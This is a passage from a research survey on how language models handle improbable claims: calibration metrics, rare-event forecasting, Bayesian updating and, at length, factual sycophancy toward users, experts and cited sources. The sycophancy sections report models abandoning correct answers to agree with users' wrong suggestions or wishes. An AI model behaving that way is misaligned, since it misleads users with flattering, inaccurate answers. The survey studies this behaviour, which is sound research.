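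Post-training does not always use the same penalty, and it can harm or improve calibration depending on the model and the method. In one family of models built on Mistral-7B, the version trained to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while a version further trained on people's or programs' preferences between answers became significantly miscalibrated. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error than their base versions, at every size and by all three measures of confidence.

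### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the overconfidence on the tests that developers use to compare their models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

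They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident.

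Right-or-wrong grading also doesn't measure how unlikely a model considers extraordinary claims. A model asked whether each of a thousand such claims is true can score almost perfectly by answering "no" every time, whether its credence in them is 40% or one in a billion. Confidence targets would help only if they were extreme. At a target of 99.99%, a model with a credence of one in 1,000 should abstain and a model with a credence of one in a million should answer "no". But a wrong "no" would then lose the model 9,999 points, as many as it would gain from 9,999 correct ones.

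### Confidence that moves too little

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 assistant models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, with a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

One of the sets, LifeEval, varies the difficulty of a question while keeping its subject the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the correct probability from US government life tables, so they did not need to know when any particular person died.

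For guesses that had to be within one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, when the correct figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, when the correct figure was 92.0%. They were overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long known in people. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise, which makes stated confidence follow difficulty only loosely, so it changes too little as questions get harder or easier.

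Averages over all 11 models hide large differences between them. The stated probabilities of Claude Haiku 3, an older chatbot, averaged 79.8%, when the correct average was 53.0%. Those of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 53.4%, when the correct average was 53.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The five reasoning models did much better than the other six, with a correlation between stated and correct probabilities of 0.94 compared with 0.48.

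Even on the hardest LifeEval questions, the correct confidence was near 10%, which is far from extraordinary. But if a model's confidence is 34% when it should be 10%, it may also be much too high when it should be one in a million. Such an error would hardly affect the usual calibration scores.

### The arithmetic of rare claims

The most common of those scores is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, for example everything between 90% and 100%. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then they average the gaps:

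calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives a credence of 1% to claims that are true one time in a million. Its estimate is too high by a factor of 10,000, but even if the test contained only such claims, they would add just under 0.01 to the calibration error. If they made up one claim in 20, they would add at most about 0.0005. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best score of any model on LifeEval, had a calibration error of 0.025 there.

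Errors can also cancel out within a bin. If half the claims are true 2% of the time and the other half are true one time in a million, a model that gives 1% to all of them has a calibration error of almost zero, even though its estimate is too low by a factor of two for the first half and too high by a factor of 10,000 for the second.

The Brier score avoids this cancelling because it scores each forecast separately. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If a claim has true probability q, forecasting f instead adds (f − q)² to the expected score. For the model that assigns 1% instead of one in a million, the addition is about 0.0001.

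*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which the Brier score, where lower is better, ranks two forecasters misleadingly. A test has 50 questions that are as uncertain as a coin flip and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips, and scores about 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but is somewhat better than chance on the coin flips, and looks clearly better with a score of about 0.1.

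A logarithmic score is more sensitive to very small probabilities. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use one for rare events and measure the loss in bits:

excess bits = q × log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) × log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − f)]

Applying both scores to the same factor of 10,000, once as credulity and once as excessive disbelief, gives:

| True probability | Model's credence | Brier loss | Loss in bits |
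|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.12 |

The Brier score penalizes the two mistakes equally. The logarithmic score penalizes excessive disbelief about eight times as heavily as credulity, and the penalty is infinite if something happens that was given a credence of exactly zero. Even so, it penalizes credulity about very rare claims only slightly. Base models are trained on a logarithmic penalty of this sort, which limits how far the explanation by Nakkiran and colleagues extends. Training removes errors that add substantially to the penalty, but lowering the credence in a very rare claim from 1% to one in a million would reduce the penalty by only about 0.014 bits.

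A more basic difficulty is finding out how often the claims are true. Even if every claim in a test turns out to be false, true ones may just be too rare to have appeared in it. If a fraction p of such claims are true, the chance that n independent claims are all false is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches about 3/p (the rule of three). About 300 claims, all false, are therefore enough to reject a frequency of 1%, but rejecting one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The largest question set that Michael and colleagues used had 3,270 items. If all of them had been extraordinary claims, and all false, that would have been enough to rule out a frequency of one in 1,000 but not one in 10,000.

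### Rare disasters in a simulated city

Because rare events are scarce, Lee and colleagues simulated them. One of their simulators was Micropolis, an open-source version of the 1989 game SimCity, in which cities grow, decay and occasionally suffer disasters. The researchers ran 15 cities to a chosen date, wrote a report on the state and history of each, and asked 24 models what would happen over the next three to ten game years. They then replayed each city 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers, and took the share of replays in which an event occurred as its true probability.

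For 940 questions, that probability was above zero but no higher than 5%, with an average of 1.5%. Every model overestimated the probability of these events, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30%, and none did better than always answering 5%. More capable models overestimated by less. In a second game, in which five civilizations compete, average forecasts for rare events ranged from 13% to 34%, while the true average was about 2%.

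Some of this overestimation comes from how the researchers chose the questions. A forecaster who cannot tell a disaster with a 1% chance from one with a 19% chance might give both 10%. If the two kinds are equally common, those forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall, but a study that selects only the 1% disasters will find them ten times too high. The constant answer of 5% also had an unfair advantage, because choosing it required knowing that no event in the set was more probable than that. A fairer baseline used the average for the same question in the other cities, and 16 of the 24 models beat it. Lee and colleagues also found that the size of the bias depended on how they asked the questions, and they ran the models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed.

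Models look better calibrated when questions are grouped by forecast instead of by true probability. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models were reasonably well calibrated on real events they gave less than a 10% chance, and that their overconfidence was worst for events they thought likely. The two groupings can give different results because a calibrated forecaster may still be unable to pick out the rarest events.

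Neither study covers extraordinary claims. Lee and colleagues excluded from the rare set 826 questions about events that never happened in 1,000 replays. By the rule of three, such events could have had any probability up to about 0.3%, so the simulation could not distinguish one in 1,000 from one in a million either. Engineers do estimate much smaller probabilities when they want to know how often a model will produce a particular harmful output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by breaking each event into a chain of likelier steps and multiplying the steps' probabilities. Methods like this could measure how rarely a model endorses a ghost story, but not whether that rate is appropriate.

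### Impossible sentences

Base models assign tiny probabilities all the time, to sentences, and it is natural to ask whether those at least put impossible events below merely unlikely ones. The parking-ticket example from Michaelov and colleagues showed that this can fail. To separate the effect of topic from that of possibility, the researchers used 154 sets of English sentences and 57 of Mandarin ones from earlier research on human readers. One English set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings:

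| Ending | Event | Fits the topic? |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | typical | yes |
| patient | unusual but possible | yes |
| guest | unusual but possible | no |
| medication | impossible | yes |
| stamp | impossible | no |

The models, from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, generally distinguished typical events from impossible ones. They did worse when the impossible word fitted the topic, and worse still when the possible event was unusual. Pairs such as "guest" and "medication" were the hardest in both languages.

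Michaelov and colleagues tracked ten Pythia models, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, through their training. Accuracy on the other comparisons generally rose as training went on. Accuracy on "guest" against "medication" never rose above chance, and if anything the larger models got worse at it.

*Shades of Zero* reports a more favourable result for five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. Their sentence probabilities clearly separated probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, such as baking a cake inside an oven, an airfryer, a freezer or a sigh. The two findings are compatible, because a sigh is both unrelated to baking and an inconceivable place to do it, while Michaelov and colleagues deliberately used sentences in which topic and possibility conflict. The impossible events in their study were also all of one type, in which a lifeless thing does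 something only a living being can do.

These are predictions about text, not answers about what is possible. A base model that prefers "medication" might still answer "no" when asked whether a medication can discover a cure. Michaelov and colleagues did not ask, because they wanted to study prediction alone. Predictions and answers could differ even more for extraordinary claims. Ghost stories and emails announcing lottery wins are common, so a model that predicts text well should give their sentences a fairly high probability, regardless of how likely the claims are to be true.

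### Updates that follow Bayes' rule loosely

The probabilities a model assigns to text can still show whether it revises its predictions consistently. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this in base models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the remark "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers measured the probability the model assigns to each author before and after the remark. Separately, they measured the probability it assigns to the remark when the favourite is Shakespeare and when it is Austen. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between the authors should be multiplied by exactly the ratio of those last two probabilities.

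They repeated this for 6,460 combinations of rival answers, evidence and preceding conversation, and calculated the correlation between the expected and actual changes, both on a logarithmic scale. A correlation of 1 would mean the two always rise and fall together. It was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and it rose steadily with model size in almost every family. An earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 by other researchers found no such improvement. Imran and colleagues suspect that its measure, based on the size of errors, penalized models for making bolder predictions.

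A high correlation does not mean that the updates are large enough. A model whose updates were always a tenth of the right size would still have a perfect correlation. Imran and colleagues also report the slope of actual changes against expected ones, which should be 1. Among the models they list, it ran from 0.30 to 0.48, so all of them updated too little. Even the largest Qwen model updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

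A slope of 0.48 raises every likelihood ratio to the power 0.48, which matters most when the evidence is very strong. A ratio of 100 has the effect of about 9. The newspaper's lottery report has a ratio of about 990 million, which would be reduced to roughly 20,000. A reader who started at one in ten million would then be far too skeptical, giving the reported ticket about a 0.2% chance of having won instead of 99%.

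No one has shown that models behave this way with evidence that strong. The experiment used everyday preferences, and its likelihoods are probabilities of exact wordings, which can be tiny for reasons unrelated to the claim. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lower when the evidence text was less probable, but they did not determine why the updates were small. They also tested only base models, so the result may not hold for assistants. In the civilization game, Lee and colleagues told post-trained models a true fact about the future and asked the same question again. When the forecast should have changed by more than five points, the models changed it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount.

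## When the user asserts the claim

Users already believe many of the claims they put to a chatbot. A model that rejects a claim when asked neutrally may endorse it because the user appears to believe it, for example after the user writes "I believe the answer is C". Researchers call this factual sycophancy.

Agreeing with a user's claim is not always sycophantic. A model may endorse a false claim because it doesn't know the claim is false, so *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tests for sycophancy only with facts that a model judges correctly. A model may also drop a wrong answer because the user supplied the right one. Some researchers have called this "progressive sycophancy", but *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) points out that it may be ordinary, appropriate updating.

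### Rewards for agreement

The standard explanation is that raters prefer answers that agree with them, so post-training makes models agreeable. The best-known support for this is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which tested five assistants on factual questions and added weakly worded opinions, such as a suggested answer followed by "but I'm really not sure". A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

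To find the cause, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and the researchers calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though people also tended to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%.

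Developers often use such choices to train a preference model, which predicts which answer people would prefer and supplies the ratings for post-training. Sharma and colleagues gave the preference model behind Claude 2 pairs of replies to users who had stated a misconception. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

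Some of their other results fit the explanation less well. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed. When the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 candidate answers, the chosen answers followed users' mistakes less often than unselected ones.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreement in three collections of human choices. In the collection used by Sharma and colleagues, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from a public website and 1.5 points in a collection from annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right. For false claims about morals and personal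 relationships, it ranged from 23.4 points in favour of agreement on the website to 2.3 points against it among the international annotators. A model trained on such data might still learn to associate agreement in general with reward, but the researchers did not train one to test this.

Automated raters can also make models more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, chosen because they seemed likely to favour agreement. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. A small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases after training on instructions that emphasized these values, compared with 36.9% when the instructions emphasized the opposite values. This three-point difference leaves most of the sycophancy unexplained.

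### Changing who makes the claim

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer a different explanation, that factual sycophancy occurs when a model gives a user's bare assertion more weight as evidence than it deserves. They treat this as a faulty case of in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer because of information in the prompt or conversation. Such updating is usually helpful, for example when a prompt corrects an outdated fact. They judge an update by the support available at the time, because a model can reach a correct answer from an unsupported guess or a wrong one from a good source.

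One study tested two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and two from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, using multiple-choice questions from many academic fields. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing one wrong option, and counted how often the model switched to it. The sentence attributed the wrong answer to the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

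All these sources swayed the models, but the credible ones did so far more often than the user, and the user had more influence than an uncredentialed third party such as the friend. When the sentence gave a source's track record, models adopted its wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. The lookup tool was especially influential, but for most models a user's report of what the tool had returned was nearly as influential. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

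Shapira and colleagues also varied who would see the answer. Some prompts told the model that the user would read it and might reply, while others said that only an independent grader would ever see it. Both versions said the score would depend only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted answers by about the same amount in both. The models were able to take the reader into account, and did so in a points game where one choice earned points only if the user received the reply.

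### Removing the weights behind deference

Similar behaviour towards users and other sources could still have separate causes inside a model. To test this, Shapira and colleagues disabled some of the weights, or parameters, in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model they collected 512 cases in which it gave up a right answer after the user had suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt. They then estimated how much setting each weight w to zero would increase the loss ℓ, which is higher when the model finds a response less probable:

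pruning score of w = average over the cases of (−w × ∂ℓ/∂w)

The derivative ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. A high score means removing the weight should make the sycophantic answers less likely. The researchers calculated a similar score, ignoring its sign, on 512 ordinary questions and instructions, and protected the weights that scored highest. Among the rest, they set the 1,000 weights with the highest pruning scores to zero, about one in every ten million.

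Pruning reduced the share of answers that Llama changed under user pressure on new questions from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's share from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. Both pruned models scored close to the originals on tests of reading, knowledge and programming.

The pruned models also responded less to claims from outside sources, although the researchers had not used any such claims to choose which weights to prune. On questions the original Llama got wrong, a reliable source giving the right answer multiplied the odds of that answer by about 460 before pruning and about 17 after (averaged on a logarithmic scale). For a user's wrong suggestion, the factor fell from about 270 to about 38. Pruning therefore weakened the effect of the useful correction more than that of the harmful suggestion in Llama, but did the reverse in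 Qwen.

The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About 30% of the weights selected this way in Qwen, and 39% in Llama, were also in the sycophancy set. Rerunning the sycophancy selection on fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, while selecting weights for plain factual recall gave about 1%. Deference to users and updating on other sources therefore depend on some of the same weights, but probably not all. The method needs access to a model's weights, so this experiment can't show whether the same is true of the four frontier models. Pruning also didn't consistently reduce flattery of users' work or agreement with their moral views, which may have other causes.

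### Approval or evidence

If models seek approval, the user should influence them most, and that influence should weaken when the user cannot see the answer. If they treat assertions as evidence, they should respond to any source, and more to reliable ones. The experiments on the frontier models clearly favour the view that models treat assertions as evidence.

The audience test can provide evidence that a model isn't working out who will judge its answer and adapting to that judge. But it can't rule out a fixed habit of agreeing, which would produce the same result whether or not the user is watching. Training that rewards agreement might create such a habit.

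Some findings are also hard to explain by evidence alone, starting with the greater weight models give to the user than to a third party without credentials. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) also found that models moved further towards a prediction when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed third party. Its tasks were to forecast how conversations would end and to judge whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. Part of the difference could be a sensible discount for hearsay, since a third party's opinion reaches the model second-hand.

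A user's wishes make a cleaner test because they are not evidence about the answer to an exam question. Shapira and colleagues tried sentences such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. Before pruning, these sentences changed 57.7% of Llama's correct answers and 73.6% of Qwen's, at least as many as statements of belief or doubt had changed. The models may have been accommodating the user or following what they interpreted as a request. They may also have favoured an option just because the prompt mentioned it, like the suggestibility Wang and Stengel-Eskin described.

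Larger models also respond to who the user is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a message that invited agreement. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 points (0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with users who seemed open to it. A profile can make a user sound better informed, and a closed-minded user may sound more certain, so some of the added agreement could also be a response to evidence.

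Both explanations are probably partly right. Giving assertions too much weight explains most of the pattern on exam questions, and something specific to the user adds to it. The two explanations can also be stages of one process, since rewards for agreement during training may be one reason models learned to overweight assertions.

The excess can be very large. If a user picks the right one of four options 60% of the time and spreads the errors evenly over the others, the user's choice has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / (0.4/3), or 4.5. The original Llama raised the odds of a user's wrong suggestion by a factor of about 270. Qwen raised them by a factor of about 13 million, which suggests that the probabilities it gave to answer letters were too extreme to treat as sensible credences.

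### The cost of less deference

If models use some of the same machinery to follow users and to accept corrections, reducing one may reduce the other. Shapira and colleagues checked this with a test in two halves. In one half, the model had initially answered each question correctly and then received a wrong suggestion. In the other, it had initially answered wrongly, and the user or a credible source suggested the right answer.

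Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. The figures for Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Since half of the suggestions were right, Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the credible sources' correct answers, a weakness that is missed if the models are compared only on their responses to users, where Opus 5 looks far better. Sonnet 5 more often made the opposite mistake, accepting at least 96% of the credible sources' wrong answers. But its adoption rate differed more between users and credible sources, by 20 points compared with 6 for Opus 5.

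The difference between the two models might only reflect how confident each was in its original answers, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself before and after a remedy for sycophancy. They used system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that warned against agreeing too readily with the user. In the open models, they also adjusted internal activity directly. The prompts did not mention outside sources, but models that became less responsive to users also became less responsive to those sources. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

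One of those prompts told the model to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing. With this prompt, Llama changed 21.8% of its right answers in response to statements of belief or doubt, down from 57.4%, and 4.3% in response to a user's wishes, down from 57.7%. But its score on a broad academic test also fell, from 57.0% to 35.9%.

The same prompt helped little when the user gave a reason, even an empty one such as "the wording rules out the other choices". Llama still changed 79.2% of its right answers, down from 89.7%. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a related weakness in stronger models. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers on its problems, but became highly vulnerable when the user backed a wrong answer with a plausible justification written by another model.

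Less deference does not always bring a model closer to Bayes' rule. Atwell and colleagues note that if a model normally updates too little on evidence, as the base models in Imran and colleagues' experiment did, pressure from the user can push it closer to the correct probability, which they call being right for the wrong reason. Their remedy is to train the model towards the probability that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own stated prior and likelihoods. This significantly reduced both sycophancy and departures from the rule. But the training enforces only consistency, so a model that assumed users were almost never wrong could still defer to them without breaking the rule.

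### Improbable claims from users

None of the exam questions involved an extraordinary claim. In the frontier-model experiments, Shapira and colleagues chose the wrong option that another model found most plausible. In the pruning tests, the wrong suggestions were random options, but even a random option on a four-choice question starts with a 25% chance of being right.

When a user asserted a wrong option, Llama's odds for it rose by a factor of 270. If a user's assertion had the same effect on every claim, a claim with a prior of one in a million would rise to about one in 3,700. The model would still answer "no", so a test that counts changed answers would detect no sycophancy, even though the user's unsupported assertion had raised the model's credence far more than it should.

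Sharma and colleagues graded their 266 misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. Both people and the preference model chose the correction more reliably when the misconception seemed less likely, which suggests that rewards for agreement are weaker for implausible claims. However, the people choosing did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and someone who believes in a ghost may rate a sceptical reply differently.

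The closest measurement of sycophancy about implausible claims comes from Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*. They wrote 349 claims in seven subject areas, including 50 paranormal claims, and had two language models produce about 32 user messages for each, ranging from sceptical to convinced. They filtered out messages that contained new evidence. The same two models then estimated the probability that each message expressed, v, and the probability that the tested model's reply expressed, c. For each claim the researchers fitted the line:

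log[c / (1 − c)] = α + β × log[v / (1 − v)]

The constant α accounts for how plausible the tested model rates the claim in general, and β measures how closely its replies follow the user. The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the replies don't vary with the user's attitude, and a score of 20 means they shift a fifth as far as the user's attitude does, in log-odds. Botas and colleagues calculated separate scores for conversations and for instructions, such as a request to write a report that takes the claim for granted. They kept only messages where an accurate answer clearly mattered.

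| Model | Conversation: all claims | Conversation: paranormal | Instructions: all claims | Instructions: paranormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 24 | 70 | 82 |
| Inkling | 18 | 13 | 45 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 15 | 65 | 73 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 5 | 34 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 8 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 11 | 19 | 13 |

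Models were not generally less likely to follow the user when a claim was implausible. Across all 18 models in the study, conversational scores averaged about 13 for paranormal claims and 14 for all claims. Claude Fable 5 hardly followed users on most subjects but did so somewhat on the paranormal. When given instructions, some models followed the user much less on paranormal claims than on other subjects, while others followed even more.

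A user who goes from 10% to 90% belief in a ghost multiplies their odds by 81. By the formula, GLM-5.2, with a score of 24, would multiply its own expressed odds by about 2.9, raising a credence of 1% to 2.8%. With its instructional score of 82, it would multiply them by about 37, raising the same credence to 27%. A change in the user's attitude alone should hardly affect the model's credence, because it is well known that many people believe in ghosts.

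These figures are less reliable for the most extreme claims. The models that estimated c had to infer a probability from ordinary prose, which seldom distinguishes one in a thousand from one in a million. Each paranormal score is also based on at most 50 claims. Botas and colleagues warn that a low score can come from rigidity, because a model that never changed its position would score zero.

A better test would keep the user's phrasing the same while making the claim steadily less probable. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) includes 540 invented claims at four levels of plausibility that would suit this test, but its subject is how false beliefs spread among AI agents.

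### Acknowledging a belief without endorsing it

A model can recognize that a user believes something without agreeing that it is true. If a user writes "I believe my house is haunted. Do I believe my house is haunted?", the answer is yes, whether or not the house is haunted. Models often get such questions wrong because they judge the claim instead of the belief. This error is nearly the opposite of sycophancy, because the model contradicts what users have said about their own beliefs.

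Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested 10 open models with 500 true and 500 false statements, using 18 phrases to introduce them. The correct answer was always yes. With "I believe", models were 28 points more accurate on true statements than on false ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain", but with "I seriously doubt" models were 14 points more accurate on false statements.

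The result for "remember" may partly reflect how people use the word, since they do not normally say that someone remembers a thing that never happened. That cannot explain the result for "certain", because people are often certain of falsehoods. In the five largest models, accuracy on false statements stayed at 73% or higher when the user claimed to be between 0% and 80% confident, then fell by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed 100%.

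The models' written reasoning suggests why. In about 43% of a sample of responses, the model checked whether the statement was true without being asked to. On false statements, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added instructions that required or forbade it. For four phrases, including "I believe" and "I think", accuracy on false statements averaged 48% without an instruction, 37% when checking was required and 81% when it was forbidden. The models could mostly do the task, but they tended to judge whether the statement was true instead.

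The statements were clearly true or clearly false, and the researchers did not grade them by how improbable they were. A good reply to a user with an extraordinary belief may have to both acknowledge the belief and dispute it. An instruction not to fact-check helps only with the acknowledgement, and Nguyen and Salim warn that it could suppress corrections users need.

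## Experts, institutions and citations

Claims often reach a chatbot attributed to someone other than the user. A user may repeat what a doctor said, a web search may return a ministry's announcement, and a pasted paragraph may cite a journal. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, credible sources changed far more answers than users did. Whether that is a fault depends on how much evidence such an attribution provides.

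### What a name is worth

An expert's word is good evidence if experts seldom make claims of that kind when they are false. Take a question with four options, and a source that picks the right one with probability r and spreads its errors evenly over the other three. The likelihood ratio of its choice is:

likelihood ratio = r / [(1 − r) / 3]

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as a benchmark for language models. A source that is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 27, and one that is right half the time has a ratio of 3. At 25%, the rate expected from guessing, the ratio is 1 and the source's choice should have no effect. Below 25%, the source's choice should count against the option it picked.

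A model usually has only a report that an expert made a claim, though, and that report may be false. Suppose the World Health Organization (WHO) would endorse half of the true health claims of some kind, and one in 10,000 of the false ones. A genuine endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 5,000. Now suppose that one in a hundred false claims of that kind circulates with an invented WHO endorsement. The likelihood ratio of a reported endorsement is then only about 50, because nearly all the endorsements attached to false claims are fake. Such a report should raise the probability of a claim from one in a million to about one in 20,000, instead of one in 200.

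A title, a journal's name or an academic layout often accompanies reliable information, but anyone can easily add one to a false claim, so it is only a cue to reliability.

### The word "expert"

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, on 900 yes-or-no questions about reading passages, multi-step reasoning and morals. The prompt attributed a single answer to one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models, and that answer was right half the time.

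When nine experts gave the wrong answer, the models agreed with them on 36.5% of the reading questions, 39.0% of the reasoning questions and 63.9% of the moral questions. When the wrong answer came from nine language models, the figures were 16.0%, 15.5% and 38.7%. Nine friends had about the same influence as nine language models. Without any advice, the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong.

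In a second experiment, the tested models saw opposite answers from one person and one other language model. They rarely changed their original answer. When they did, they sided with the person 81% to 95% of the time if that person was an expert, depending on the type of question. If the person was a friend, they did so only 28% to 40% of the time and usually sided with the other language model.

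Bajaj and Tiganj stress that the advice carried no information, since it was wrong as often as right. The models had no way to detect this, so it is fairer to ask whether they gave experts more weight than real experts deserve. In Llama's measured probabilities on the reading questions, nine mistaken experts multiplied the odds of their answer by about 2,900 on average, compared with about 40 for nine language models and 10 for nine friends. If the nine experts answer independently, a factor of 2,900 corresponds to each being right about 71% of the time, which is a modest assumption. The factor for friends corresponds to 56%, hardly better than a coin flip, even though the answers are in the passage. By this reckoning, Llama gave the friends too little weight, unless they had copied from one another.

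Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, compared the word "expert" with a stated record of accuracy. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, without letting them reason first. Then they added a sentence attributing one wrong option to some source. The table shows how often a model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly before:

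| Model | A subject expert | Most people | A source correct 20% of the time | Correct 50% | Correct 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |

On a question with ten options, the likelihood ratio should rise from about 2 for a source right 20% of the time to 81 for one right 90% of the time. Gemma's answers followed that pattern best. Claude responded only to the 90% source, GPT-5.4 barely distinguished the three accuracy levels, and Qwen did not distinguish them. In every model, the word "expert" alone changed more answers than a stated accuracy of 90%, though for Gemma the difference was small.

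Deference of this kind can still be useful. The models answered 49.9% of the questions correctly when the prompt included an irrelevant extra sentence. Their accuracy fell to 30.0% when an expert endorsed a wrong option and rose to 84.9% when an expert endorsed the right one. By those figures, an expert who was right more than about 36% of the time would have improved their scores overall. Deference is dangerous when someone has chosen the "expert's" answer to mislead the model.

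Guo and colleagues tested much weaker authorities on three small reasoning models with two to three billion parameters. They added "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to exam questions, or replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog", and ran each prompt hundreds of times to estimate the probability of every answer. One Qwen model wrote in its reasoning, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." The professor had the most influence, but the friend and the dog had almost equal influence, and both raised the odds of the option they endorsed.

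The increase followed a simple rule:

new odds of the endorsed option = old odds × e^(α + η)

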